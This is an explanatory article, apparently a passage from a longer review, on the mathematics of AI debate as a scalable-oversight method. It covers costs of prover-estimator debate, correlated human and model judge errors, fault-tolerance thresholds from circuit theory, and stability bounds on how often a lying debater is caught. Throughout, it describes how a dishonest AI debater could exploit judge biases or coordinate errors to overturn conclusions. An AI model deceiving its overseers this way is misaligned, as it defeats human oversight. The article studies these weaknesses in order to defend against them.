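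The condition makes small lies harmless. An honest Bob estimates each probability himself and stops the debate if Alice's figure differs from his by 1/(300*K*) or more. His own estimate may be slightly off, but he almost never lets through an error of 1/(200*K*) or more. If he doesn't stop the debate, Alice has in effect run the computation with slightly different human judges. This provably changes the final probability by less than 1/150.

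### What the theorem promises, and at what price

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5 for any problem that a *K*-Lipschitz computation can decide. This means Alice wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true and she argues honestly, and at most 40% of the time when her claim is false. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens this gap. If each debate is right 60% of the time, the majority verdict of about 65 independent debates is right 95% of the time.

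The judge needs on the order of *K*<sup>2</sup> human answers, because detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many answers. This number doesn't depend on *T* unless *K* does. Running the computation without a debate takes up to *T* human answers. If *K* grows in proportion to √*T*, as it does in the contract example with evenly split opinions, *K*<sup>2</sup> grows in proportion to *T* and the debate saves nothing. The savings grow with the length of the computation only if *K* grows more slowly than √*T*, and they grow fastest if *K* stays constant.

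The constants are also large. When Bob stops the debate, the judge collects 192 × (150*K*)<sup>2</sup> × ln 100 answers. For *K* = 1, this gives the 20 million answers mentioned earlier:

192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

With these constants, the debate reduces the number of human answers needed only if the plain computation needs more than 20 million. For *K* = 10, the threshold is two billion.

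A better analysis could lower these numbers. The proof needs the poll to land within 1/1,200 of the true probability 98% of the time, and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this with about 3.3 million answers, a sixth as many. The researchers also checked the theorem in Lean with somewhat different constants, and advise readers to trust the Lean version if in doubt. Even so, millions of answers to one question are far more than a training process could collect, so the result is mainly useful for showing how the number of answers needed grows.

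The debaters have even more work, because they have to go through the whole argument. Alice reports 20 midpoints in the halved computation, but here she states a probability for every one of the *T* steps. Each probability depends on the bits before it, so the debaters have to settle those bits first. Bob can object directly to a faulty step, so he no longer makes the series of choices that caused his errors to build up with depth, but he has to check every step.

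In the proof, an honest debater may miss the required accuracy at each step with probability at most 1/(50*T*), which keeps the total chance of a bad estimate below 2%. For the 10,000 clauses, this limit is one miss in 500,000. To stay within it, each debater simulates about 60 million human answers per step when *K* is 1, and more when *K* is larger. These answers are the model's predictions of what people would say, so they take computing power but no human time.

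Writing everything out also limits the protocol to questions whose arguments a patient person could in principle check by reading from beginning to end. Counting the primes below 2<sup>1,000</sup> takes far too many steps for that, although a recursive debate with flawless players could settle the count in 1,000 levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether some intermediate model could handle longer computations and still give the honest side an efficient strategy.

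### Errors that everyone shares

Large polls don't help if most people have the same wrong belief about a question. Twenty million answers would only measure that belief very precisely, and an honest Alice would have to predict it to win.

The *K*-Lipschitz condition doesn't help either, because it depends on the largest change to any single question. If everyone answers one question wrongly, the real and ideal human answers to it differ by 100 percentage points. The bound on the change in the final probability is then *K*, which is no limit at all once *K* is 1 or more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong on an arbitrary set of questions of limited size, or gives arbitrary answers on a randomly chosen set.

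In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) suggested a partial answer. The theorems compare a debate with a computation in which people answer questions at every leaf, and which is too large to run in full. Even a perfect debate only reproduces the result of that computation, so if people are systematically wrong about some questions, the computation itself has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

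Irving thought this was a lot to ask and proposed building the robustness into the debate. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction η of questions drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob fixes a rule that marks at most a fraction η of the distribution as unreliable. Whenever the debate would use the human answer to a marked question, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives every permitted set of errors.

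For the claim that rests on a majority of 99 papers, suppose the distribution gives equal weight to one question about each paper and η is 10%, so Bob can mark nine questions. If 60 papers support the claim, he can reduce the majority to 51 against 48, and Alice still wins. If 58 support it, he can overturn the majority. If the claim needed all 99 papers, Bob could defeat it by marking one question.

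But the result depends on the distribution of questions. If it covers everything people might ask, the 99 questions about these papers are a tiny fraction, and Bob can mark them all. A commenter on the post gave an extreme example, in which the debate is about whether one computer program ever stops running and the oracle can answer this for any program. Bob can mark every question that bears on this program, since they are a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs. Alice then has little chance unless she can prove the answer without the oracle.

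The alternative is to use the questions that debates end on. Developers can observe these by running the trained debaters, but they would still have to assume that people are mostly right about them. Irving warned that debaters might concentrate on strange questions that people judge unreliably. If people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, but half of all debates end on questions from that 1%, the judge is wrong in half the debates.

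Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure η when many of the important questions have no known answers. Irving replied that in some cases a team of experts with more time could give more accurate answers to a sample of questions. Another option is to raise η until the system stops making progress on some useful task, then lower it a little. This gives the strictest setting that still lets the system do useful work, but that setting may not be safe. Irving indicated that he doesn't think this option is great, but he expects to need the same compromise for several safety settings.

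A rule that covers every possible question is also too large for Bob to write down. Irving would save a copy of Bob, named Cliff, at the start of the debate and ask Cliff whether to reject each question. Cliff returns to the same saved state every time, so Bob can't change the rule halfway through. The judge can test Cliff on sample questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. However, Cliff would have to work out in advance which human errors could matter anywhere in the tree. Irving considered building the rule during the debate instead, but different branches can use the same question, and he didn't see how to divide the permitted rejections among the branches.

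### Are language models reliable judges?

People can't judge every debate in a large training run, so developers usually train a model on a limited number of human judgments and use it as the judge instead. This adds the model's errors to the human ones.

Both kinds of error matter if developers want to use debate to supervise AI safety research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that such research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They worry that AI researchers could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive. They add that debate may not solve this, because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, also warn that human evaluators' biases can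 lead to systematic errors in oversight.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict experts' judgments of research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study used these scores to select 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher confidently judged one clearly better. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time and the worst about 41%, while guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

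With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so their ranking means little. The comparison with people is also uneven. An online commenter on *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers could talk to each other before settling on their scores, while the models could not. Before talking, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. One of the study's authors accepted that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their scores.

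The kinds of mistakes models made matter more for debate than their average error rate. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. A judge can partly correct for this by looking at both orders, as the study did. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 correctly judged 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions, but its overall score implies that it correctly judged only a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same question. The sample is small, but a liar who could steer debates towards such pairs would do much better than the average error rate suggests.

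Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested something closer to finding a flaw in an argument. They paired each of 1,858 experiments from published machine learning papers with a version containing one deliberate methodological flaw. Models had to pick the sound version regardless of which came first, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded 77.9% of the time. Human reviewers estimated that 86% of the items were valid, so some apparent mistakes may be faults in the test. But models tended to choose flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional, and a dishonest debater could easily learn to write that way.

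The questions in both tests are harder than a leaf question should be. A debate about two research proposals is supposed to end on a much narrower question, such as whether a planned control group is missing, and a judge who can't rank the proposals may still answer that correctly.

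## Can reliable conclusions be built from unreliable steps?

A noisy search can keep Bob on the right path through the tree. It doesn't help if errors at some leaves have spread up level by level, so that the full computation the debate represents gives the wrong answer.

Engineers face this problem with electronic circuits. A gate in a circuit takes a few yes-or-no inputs and produces one yes-or-no output, much as the agreed function in a debate turns the answers to subclaims into an answer to the claim. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a network of gates can compute if every gate sometimes fails. If a gate fails with probability *e* and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability *p*, its output can in general be wrong with probability up to *e* + 3*p*. Each step adds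 error, and a deep enough network may be no better than a coin toss. But von Neumann found that a gate that outputs the majority of its three inputs can be more reliable than those inputs, provided they should all have the same value and their errors are independent.

### An AND tree and a majority tree

The following two calculations show how much the combining function matters. In the first tree, a claim is true only if both its subclaims are true, as in the halved computation. Suppose the judge rejects 1% of true leaves at random, and someone collects verdicts on all the leaves. A true claim one level up survives only if the judge accepts both leaves, so its error rate is

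*p*′ = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> = 2*p* − *p*<sup>2</sup>.

For small *p*, the error rate roughly doubles with each level up. After six levels, a true claim has a 47% chance of being rejected, and after ten it is almost always rejected.

If one of the 32 leaves is false, the tree accepts the claim only if the judge wrongly accepts that leaf and also accepts the other 31, which happens 0.7% of the time. An AND tree therefore rarely accepts a false claim, but it also rejects most long arguments for true claims.

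In the second tree, each claim rests on three subclaims that are all true if the claim is true and all false if it is false, like three experiments that test one hypothesis. The majority decides. With independent errors, the error rate one level up is

*p*′ = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup>),

where 3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup> is the chance that at least two of the three answers are wrong. With a leaf error of 10%, that chance is 2.8%, and a gate error of 1% raises it to 3.7%.

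| Levels above the leaves | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two, all leaves true | 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 15% | 28% | 47% |
| Majority of three, *e* = 1% | 10% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Majority of three, *e* = 20% | 10% | 22% | 27% | 31% | 34% | 36% | 38% |

The second row settles near *e* + 3*e*<sup>2</sup>, or 1.03%. It can't fall below *e*, because nothing corrects the last gate's errors. If a computer counts the votes, *e* is practically zero, and an error of 10% at the leaves falls to 0.0016% after three levels. In an ordinary-language argument, *e* would also include the chance that someone misjudges what the three answers imply for the claim.

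### The noise threshold

The third row climbs towards 50% although it uses the same majority vote, because its gates fail too often. The limit for three-input gates is one in six. Suppose each input is right only 51% of the time. A perfect majority of three is right about 51.5% of the time, so it multiplies the lead over a coin toss by 3/2. Gate failures multiply that lead by 1 − 2*e*. The lead grows only if (3/2)(1 − 2*e*) is greater than 1, so *e* must be less than 1/6.

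Von Neumann saw that his own method fails at this point. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved in 1991 that no other arrangement of three-input gates does better in a formula, which is a circuit shaped like a tree. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to gates with any odd number *k* of inputs. Formulas can reliably compute every yes-or-no function if, and only if, the gate error is below

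½ − 2<sup>*k*−2</sup>/(*kB*),

where *B* is the number of ways to choose (*k* − 1)/2 items from *k* − 1. This gives 17% for three inputs, 23% for five and 44% for 99, the number of papers in the earlier example. Evans and Schulman explain the limit by considering a formula that only has to remember one bit. The obvious method is to take the majority of several copies at every level. If the gates are too noisy for that, the bit fades away, and so does everything the formula might have computed from it.

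With two-input gates, a majority vote isn't possible, and the noise threshold is lower. Unger (2007) proved in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* that it is about 8.9%. However, Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023) showed in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* that two-input gates can tolerate noise up to 1/6 if wires can carry a third symbol that signals an error. A debate might similarly benefit from letting someone answer "I can't tell" instead of requiring a yes or no, although the theorem covers only random noise.

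### Why noise costs depth and size

A majority vote only preserves an answer. To reach a new conclusion, the tree also needs steps that combine different claims, and these increase the error. Reliable circuits therefore alternate between steps that compute and steps that correct errors.

Suppose a tree has ten levels of AND and 1,024 leaves, and Alice supports every AND claim with three separate arguments and takes a majority vote on them. If the votes are exact and 5% of leaf answers are wrong, a true claim's error rate is 2.7% after the first AND and vote, 0.8% after the second and less than 0.1% after the third. But the votes make the tree 20 levels deep and increase the number of leaves to 6<sup>10</sup>, about 60 million. This simple model has a threshold too. If more than about 10.8% of leaf answers are wrong, each AND adds more error than the vote removes, so the error rate rises.

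Von Neumann's construction also tolerates failing gates if the gate error is below 0.73%, far less than the 1/6 limit for pure voting. With a gate error of 0.41%, for example, each vote reduces the error from 2% to about 0.5%, and the next computing step raises it back to 2%. Each added level roughly triples the number of gates, so 20 levels take about 3.5 billion gates, and von Neumann called the procedure impractical.

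Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, proved that some extra depth is unavoidable. Each noisy gate passes on at most a fraction 1 − 2*e* of the information that its inputs carry about a given leaf. To make up for the loss, the leaf's value has to reach the root by many routes, and these need a deeper tree. For a function that uses all the leaves of a *d*-level tree of *k*-input gates, the reliable version needs a depth of at least

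*d* · log *k*/log((1 − 2*e*)*k*),

minus a constant. With three inputs, this adds 2% to the depth at a gate error of 1%, and 25% at a gate error of 10%. Von Neumann's method needs more than this minimum. Close to its threshold, nearly all the levels have to correct errors and few are left for computing.

Making a circuit reliable takes fewer gates if the circuit can reuse intermediate results. Kalai, Lewko and Rao report in *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* that earlier work showed that a circuit of *s* gates can be made reliable with a number of gates proportional to *s* log *s*, and that some circuits need that many.

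### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Researchers studying game-playing programs found errors growing in a setting closer to debate. These programs use a method called minimax, which looks several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. In a game without draws, a position is a win for the player to move if at least one move wins, and a loss if every move loses. The search therefore alternates between "there is" and "for every", like the formulas behind the 2018 debate theorem.

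Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that, contrary to what people had assumed, searching deeper doesn't always lead to better moves. On an infinite class of game trees, deeper search makes the choice of move more and more random unless it reaches the end of the game. In the simplest of these trees, a winning position has one winning and one losing move, and a lost position has two losing moves. Suppose the program randomly misjudges 10% of the positions it scores. If it scores only the positions right after its own move, it picks the winning move 90% of the time. By a simple calculation, searching one level deeper reduces this to 86%, and the next three levels reduce it to 83%, 77% and 73%. After nine extra levels it is about 53%.

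The cause is the same as in the AND tree. To recognise that the opponent has lost, the program must correctly judge every reply the opponent could make. Nau found that as the search deepens, all available moves become increasingly likely to get the same score, so the program has to choose between them at random. Nau later showed that for evaluation functions with certain properties, the effect occurs on any tree where every position has the same, sufficiently large number of moves. Don Beal and Judea Pearl also studied such pathological games in the 1980s.

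Chess programs nevertheless play better when they search deeper. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, compared Beal's model, which only distinguishes wins from losses, with one that scores positions on a continuous scale. Only Beal's model was pathological, meaning that deeper search gave worse results. Positions near the root are often close to undecided, but further down one side may be clearly ahead, so a scoring error of the same size is less likely to make a win look like a loss. Similarity between neighbouring positions also prevents this pathology.

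Another remedy is to recognise decided positions early. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested one program with each of two evaluation functions. Deeper search made the program's moves worse when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels.

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues brought these explanations together in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010). According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), they found that the effect is strongest when positions have many moves, neighbouring positions differ a lot and the scores are coarse. They also found it in some parts of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah.

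### Does a deeper debate have the same problem?

When perfect players know which leaves the judge gets wrong, their debate is a minimax search over the judge's verdicts. In the game tree above, if the judge errs on 10% of leaves, the wrong side wins more than a third of six-level debates. When neither debater knew about the errors, random judge errors made the wrong side win equally often at any depth.

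The exceptions found in games suggest when deeper debates might still be worthwhile. The judge could be more accurate about narrow claims than about broad ones, which is the main reason for holding a debate. In this tree, small errors double about every two levels, so the judge's error rate would have to halve every two levels to offset this. The rules could also let a debate end as soon as a claim is obviously true or false. Graded answers might help too, and the critic in prover-estimator debate already gives probabilities. But in games these features help against scoring errors that no player deliberately exploits, so it isn't clear they would be enough in a debate.

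The threshold theorems are harder to carry over because they need independent errors. To keep errors independent in a later design, von Neumann had to replace each wire with a bundle of wires and shuffle them between votes, because wires from the same gate share its mistakes. No such shuffle exists for people or language models. AISI notes that the biases of human judges are highly correlated, both over time and between judges. *TRACE* (2026) argues that the biases of language models on a panel are also correlated, even when the models come from different companies, because they learned from overlapping texts.

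The theorems also assume that faults occur by chance. A tree of three-way majority votes 20 levels deep has about 3.5 billion leaves, and if the votes are exact, it can tolerate random errors in 10% of the leaves. But a liar who can choose the errors can flip the final answer by corrupting only 2<sup>20</sup> leaves, or 0.03% of the total, because two wrong answers out of three are enough to flip each vote.

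Kalai and colleagues show that formulas can be partly protected against deliberate faults. They let an adversary who knows the whole formula replace a gate's output with one of its inputs. Their formulas still compute the correct output as long as the adversary corrupts slightly less than a tenth of the gates on every path from root to leaf. The proof turns the formula into a game that resembles a debate. One player has an input for which the formula gives 0, and the other has an input for which it gives 1. They move down the tree from the root, with the first player choosing the branch at each AND gate and the second at each OR gate, until they reach a variable on which their inputs differ. If the players can do this despite errors in their messages, then there is a formula that withstands faults in its gates.

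Protecting a formula of depth 20 this way against five faulty AND gates and five faulty OR gates on every path increases its depth to 130. The adversary is weaker than a dishonest debater, because a faulty gate still gives the right output when all its inputs are right and agree. In von Neumann's model, where a faulty gate can output anything, an adversary needs to corrupt only the last gate. Both players in the game are trying to find a difference, whereas in a debate one side wants the search to fail.

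### Is there a threshold theorem for arguments?

AISI lists this as an open problem. In prover-estimator debate, an argument needs several independent pieces of evidence to be stable. AISI asks whether a theorem like those for circuits could turn unstable arguments in natural language into stable ones.

One obstacle is that von Neumann started with a known network, so he could build three copies and be sure they all computed the same thing. In a debate, Alice writes the tree as she goes, and three copies of her argument would all contain the same flaw. She needs three different arguments for the same claim, and they may not exist. Current protocols reject fragile arguments instead of repairing them. Li and colleagues defend this as a natural restriction, since an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgment at every step deserves suspicion if a single piece of evidence can overturn it.

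Several papers from 2026 prove related results about unreliable problem-solvers. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers a chain of *n* calls to a language model in which one mistake ruins everything after it. Suppose that at every step the right answer is more likely than each of *A* possible wrong ones by a margin of at least γ. Then the chain fails with probability at most *Q* if each step takes the most common answer among

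2 ln(*An*/*Q*)/γ<sup>2</sup>

samples. With a margin of 20 percentage points, ten possible wrong answers and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 500 samples per step for 20 steps and about 1,040 for a million. The cost grows slowly with length, but the margin has to hold at every step. If the model's most likely answer at one step is wrong, more samples only make the failure more certain.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses a similar scheme, in which a model draws several candidates for each reasoning step and continues from the most common one. In one example, a chain has 12 steps, each with a 3% error rate. If errors are independent, the chain is error-free 69% of the time, and taking a majority of three at every step would raise this to at least 97%. The paper leaves open the empirical question of whether real reasoning fits this statistical model.

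*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) comes closest to a general threshold theorem. It covers solvers of any kind, including people and language models, combined by sequencing, voting, checking and recursion. Its main result concerns checking. Suppose an answer is right 60% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds by 90/30, to 9 to 2, so an accepted answer is right 82% of the time. If three independent checkers accept it, the odds are 81 to 2, or 98%. Checkers whose verdicts carry any information are good enough if there are enough independent ones. This threshold is much more lenient than 1/6, partly because the calculation assumes the verdicts are combined without error.

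But Aksu also proves that voting can't remove all the error if a shared cause can make most voters likely to be wrong together. His theorem therefore depends on the same independence that natural-language arguments may lack. It also treats the checkers' error rates as given, whereas a dishonest debater would look for wrong answers that all the checkers accept.

The kind of theorem AISI wants would have to specify where Alice can get more independent support for a claim and how to tell that the support is independent. AISI treats the second question as a separate research problem and asks whether debates could settle it.

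## Which arguments stop errors from growing?

The threshold theorems for circuits assume that errors are independent, but a liar can arrange false answers in the most damaging pattern. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore used a condition called stability, which makes no assumption about how errors are related. An argument is stable if a small chance of error in each subclaim can cause only a small chance of error in the conclusion. Li and colleagues later designed a simpler protocol that uses the same condition, and proved that no protocol of its kind can do much better.

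### How far can small errors move a conclusion?

Consider a single split. Let *z* = (*z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>*q*</sub>) be the correct answers to the *q* subclaims, and let *M* be the agreed function that turns them into an answer to the claim. An opponent replaces *z* with random answers *z*′. The only restriction is that each *z*′<sub>*i*</sub> may differ from *z*<sub>*i*</sub> with probability at most τ. The split is ρ-stable if, for every τ above zero and every such *z*′,

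P[*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)] ≤ ρτ.

If ρ is 4 and each answer is wrong at most 1% of the time, the conclusion is wrong at most 4% of the time, even if the errors are perfectly coordinated.

The restriction applies to each subclaim's overall chance of error. An earlier version of the prover-estimator paper used conditional probabilities instead, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake.

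Suppose a conclusion needs all *q* subclaims, and all of them are true. The opponent picks one at random and gives a wrong answer for it. Each subclaim's answer is then wrong with probability 1/*q*, but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is at least *q*. ρ can't be larger than *q*, because if each answer is wrong with probability at most τ, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most *q*τ. With 99 subclaims, an error rate of about 1% in each can overturn the conclusion every time.

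A majority vote amplifies errors much less. If two thirds of the published papers support a claim, the opponent has to overturn a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those in favour. If the opponent chooses that quarter at random, each supporting paper is wrong 25% of the time and the conclusion is wrong every time, so ρ is 4. Apart from rounding, ρ doesn't depend on the number of papers. With 99 papers, 66 are in favour and the opponent has to overturn 17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

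The margin affects ρ, though. If all 99 papers support the claim, ρ is about 2. If only 50 do, one bad paper reverses the result and ρ is 50.

Stability can also differ between a claim and its denial. Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 has a factor in one of *q* ranges, and she is right. Her conclusion fails only if the answer about that one range is wrong, so ρ is 1. To argue that the number is prime, she has to deny that any of the *q* ranges contains a factor, so ρ is *q*, the highest possible value. The obfuscated argument about factors is therefore as unstable as an argument of its width can be.

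### A linear program for stability

A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would change the conclusion. When all *q* subclaims must hold, any one of them is a sensitive block. In the vote, any 17 supporting papers form one. The opponent's strategy amounts to giving each sensitive block *B* a probability. Dividing these probabilities by τ turns them into weights *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, and the opponent's best result is the solution of a linear program:

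maximise Σ<sub>*B*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, subject to *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≥ 0 and, for every subclaim *i*, Σ<sub>*B* containing *i*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≤ 1.

The opponent puts as much weight as possible on the sensitive blocks while keeping the total weight on any subclaim to at most 1. The maximum is the fractional block sensitivity, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a split is ρ-stable exactly when this number is at most ρ. If every weight had to be 0 or 1, the maximum would be the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. The 66 supporting papers have room for three such blocks of 17, and fractional weights raise the total to 3.9.

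Every linear program has a dual, which here describes the checker's problem. The checker gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, as a measure of how closely to inspect it:

minimise Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, subject to *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0 and, for every sensitive block *B*, Σ<sub>*i* in *B*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 1.

The checker has to give each sensitive block a total weight of at least 1, while using as little weight overall as possible. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) calls the two solutions the fractional packing number and the fractional hitting number. They are equal by a standard theorem on linear programs. When all *q* subclaims must hold, each needs a weight of 1, for a total of *q*. In the vote, each supporting paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the others get 0, for a total of 66/17.

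This number was already known in the study of how many queries it takes to check something. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) defines randomized certificate complexity as the smallest expected number of queries that suffices for a randomized verifier. This complexity equals the fractional block sensitivity up to a constant factor.

### A debate that checks stability

The protocol of Li and colleagues puts the dual program to work. Everyone agrees in advance on the combining function, the depth *d* and a limit ρ. Alice states her answer to the original question, and the debate then repeats the first four of these steps at each level:

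1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* subclaims and answers all of them. If the combining function doesn't turn these answers into the answer she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If the total weight exceeds ρ, her argument is too sensitive and she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks subclaim *i* with probability *t*<sub>*i*</sub>/Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *t*<sub>*j*</sub>.
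4. Alice's answer to that subclaim becomes the claim under dispute.
5. After *d* levels, the judge answers the remaining question. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, when most don't. Bob gives the 66 papers equal weights and picks one at random. At most 49 of the 99 papers support the claim, so at least 17 of the 66 don't, and he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking one of those. If Alice had said that 50 papers supported it, Bob would have rejected the argument at step 2 under any limit below 50.

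The program can have nearly 2<sup>*q*</sup> constraints for an arbitrary combining function, but a vote is easy because the supporting papers are interchangeable. This is one reason to agree on a simple function at the start.

### Why a liar loses at least once in ρ<sup>*d*</sup> runs

Suppose Alice defends a false claim at some level and passes the first two checks. Let *B* be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. *B* can't be empty, because correct answers to every subclaim would lead to the correct answer for the claim, and hers is incorrect. *B* is also a sensitive block, because reversing her answers in *B* makes every answer correct, which changes her false conclusion to the true one.

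Bob's weights give every sensitive block a total of at least 1, and all his weights together come to at most ρ. His chance of picking a subclaim that she has answered wrongly is therefore

Σ<sub>*i* in *B*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *t*<sub>*j*</sub> ≥ 1/ρ.

If he picks one, she has to defend another false claim at the next level, and the argument applies again. This holds whatever has happened so far, so the lower bounds multiply:

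P[Alice loses] ≥ ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>.

If Alice fails a check along the way, she loses sooner. The proof doesn't assume that Bob can recognise a false subclaim or that Alice's errors are independent.

With ρ = 4, 99 subclaims per split and three levels, Alice loses at least one debate in 64. The tree has 99<sup>3</sup> leaves, or about 970,000. If every subclaim had to hold, the bound would be one in 970,000. At that rate, catching a liar with 95% probability would take about 2.9 million debates, compared with 191 with the votes.

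The following table applies the bound to three levels of votes among 99 papers, with the same margin at every level.

| Papers in favour | Papers that must be wrong to overturn the vote | ρ | ρ<sup>3</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 17 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 162 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |

For a tree with *N* leaves, ρ<sup>*d*</sup> equals *N*<sup>ln ρ/ln *q*</sup>. The exponent is 1 when every subclaim must hold, and 0.3 when ρ is 4 and *q* is 99. Stability can make the number of debates grow much more slowly with the size of the argument, but it doesn't stop the growth.

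The same pattern holds for the tree of three-way majority votes that a liar could overturn by corrupting 0.03% of its leaves. When all three subclaims are true, the liar must answer two of them wrongly to change the vote, so ρ is 3/2. Over 20 levels, Bob's chance of finding an error in one debate is (2/3)<sup>20</sup>, the same 0.03%. He needs a few thousand debates to find one, although the tree has 3.5 billion leaves.

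One fragile step doesn't ruin a deep argument. If the rules set a separate limit for each level, the same proof gives a bound equal to the product of those limits. For example, an argument might start with a split into ten subclaims that must all hold, then support each with two levels of votes at ρ = 4. Its bound would be one in 160. Ten such fragile splits in a row would give a bound of one in 10 billion.

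### Could a better protocol need fewer questions?

Li and colleagues prove that ρ<sup>*d*</sup> is also close to the minimum, for any protocol that can use human judgment only by asking questions. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker. This checker sees the whole tree, can talk to Alice as much as it likes, and can choose each question in the light of earlier answers. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the checker asks *m* questions. Then there is another possible pattern of human answers that reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most *m*ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>. To be right with probability 1 − *Q* in both cases, the checker needs

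*m* ≥ (1 − 2*Q*)ρ<sup>*d*</sup>

questions. If ρ<sup>*d*</sup> is 64 and the checker may be wrong 10% of the time, it needs at least 52.

The proof finds a sensitive block of leaves that the checker rarely inspects. When the claim is true, the checker asks each leaf question with some probability, and these probabilities add up to at most *m*. *R* is the sensitivity of the whole tree, viewed as one function of its leaves. If a sensitive block is chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights in the opponent's linear program, each leaf is in the chosen block with probability at most 1/*R*. The checker therefore asks at most *m*/*R* questions inside the chosen block on average, so there is at least one block where the expected number of questions is at most *m*/*R*.

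Suppose we reverse the human answers in that block. The claim is now false, but a lying Alice can still send the messages an honest Alice would have sent for the true claim. The checker can detect this only if it asks a question inside the block, which happens with probability at most *m*/*R*.

We still need to show that *R* is at least ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. At the top split, some sensitive block of subclaims gets at most 1/ρ of the checker's attention. Within each of those subclaims, some sensitive block of its own subclaims gets at most 1/ρ of the attention that subclaim gets, and so on down to the leaves. In the example with 66 of 99 papers in favour, the liar needs errors in 17 supporting papers at each of three levels, which is 4,913 of the 287,496 leaves that support the claim, or 1.7%.

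Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) had already studied how such measures behave when the output of one function feeds into another, in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*. Their results show why the fractional weights matter in a deep tree. One of their examples is a function of six variables that has at most four non-overlapping sensitive blocks. Earlier work had assumed that this number would multiply by 4 with every level of nesting, but they showed that the long-run factor is 4.5. Counting only non-overlapping blocks would therefore underestimate how well a liar can hide an error in a tree with many levels.

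The lower bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it is consistent with the halved computation, where a flawless Bob wins every debate and the judge checks only one step. Both halves must be right at every level, so ρ<sup>*d*</sup> is 2<sup>20</sup>, and Bob has gone through all the program's million steps to find the fault. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate also reduces the judge's work to one question but takes time proportional to the whole tree.

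### What might get round the limit?

The lower bound requires every leaf to ask a different question. If all the leaves ask the same one, a single answer is enough, however many levels the tree has. The proof also allows the human answers to form any pattern, so that knowing the answer to one question doesn't help predict another. Real judgments are more regular. For example, someone who knows that a laboratory's equipment was faulty can doubt all of its papers at once, and a model trained on human judgments learns many such regularities. It isn't clear how to turn these regularities into a guarantee.

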